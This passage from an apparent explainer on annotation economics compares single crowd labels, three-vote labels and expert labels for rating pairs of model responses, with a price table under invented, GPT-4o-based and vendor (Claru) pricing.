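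If the $30,000 team could choose its 375 items for review that well, and 59% of them had a wrong label, the net gain would rise from 75 to 184 correct labels, at about $16 each. Those 184 would still be only 1% of the 18,000.

Unlike targeted reviews, random reviews let the team estimate how often its expert and its ordinary raters agree. With 375 reviews, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, enough to show whether the raters are closer to 60% accurate or to 80%. But 375 reviews are too few to find a mistake confined to one subject, because spreading them over ten subjects would leave a margin of about 15 points on each.

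### The same sums with published prices

The invented expert is cheap by current standards. At $250 an hour, $8 pays for less than two minutes. The next table repeats the calculation with the same budget and accuracies but other prices:

- **Existing prompts:** GPT-4o writes both responses for half a cent in total, an ordinary label costs $0.67, and an expert takes five minutes at $250 an hour.
- **Written prompts:** the same, except that a person writes each prompt for $0.75.
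- **Claru's prices:** half a cent for preparation, $0.09 for an ordinary label and $100 for an expert label.

| Prices | One ordinary label | Three ordinary labels | One expert label | Expert price that would match single labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 3,200 | 2,765 | 2,259 | $5.50 |
| Existing prompts | 7,111 | 4,803 | 921 | $2.70 |
| Written prompts | 3,380 | 3,507 | 890 | $4.93 |
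| Claru's prices | 50,526 | 35,195 | 192 | $0.38 |

With existing prompts, single labeling is worth almost eight times as much per dollar as expert labels. To match it, an expert label would have to cost $2.70, which pays for 39 seconds of the expert's time, about half of what it takes to read a pair of short summaries. When a person writes the prompts, three votes are a slightly better use of the budget than one.

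Claru's crowd price in the last row is probably for simpler jobs than comparing two long answers, since $0.09 pays for only 27 seconds of work at $12 an hour. The team also couldn't afford Claru's expert labels if the company sells only full batches, because 600 labels cost twice the whole budget.

All these figures are based on an expert costing 31 times as much as an ordinary rater or, at Claru's prices, over 1,000 times as much. In the 2010 verb experiment, adjudication cost only 1.2 times as much as a label.

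At these prices, even very inaccurate ordinary raters are the better purchase as long as their mistakes are independent. With existing prompts, the $20.83 expert beats single labeling only if ordinary raters are right less than 57% of the time. At Claru's prices, that threshold is about 51%, barely better than guessing. The approximation probably overstates the value of labels that inaccurate, and it doesn't apply to questions where most raters pick the wrong response.
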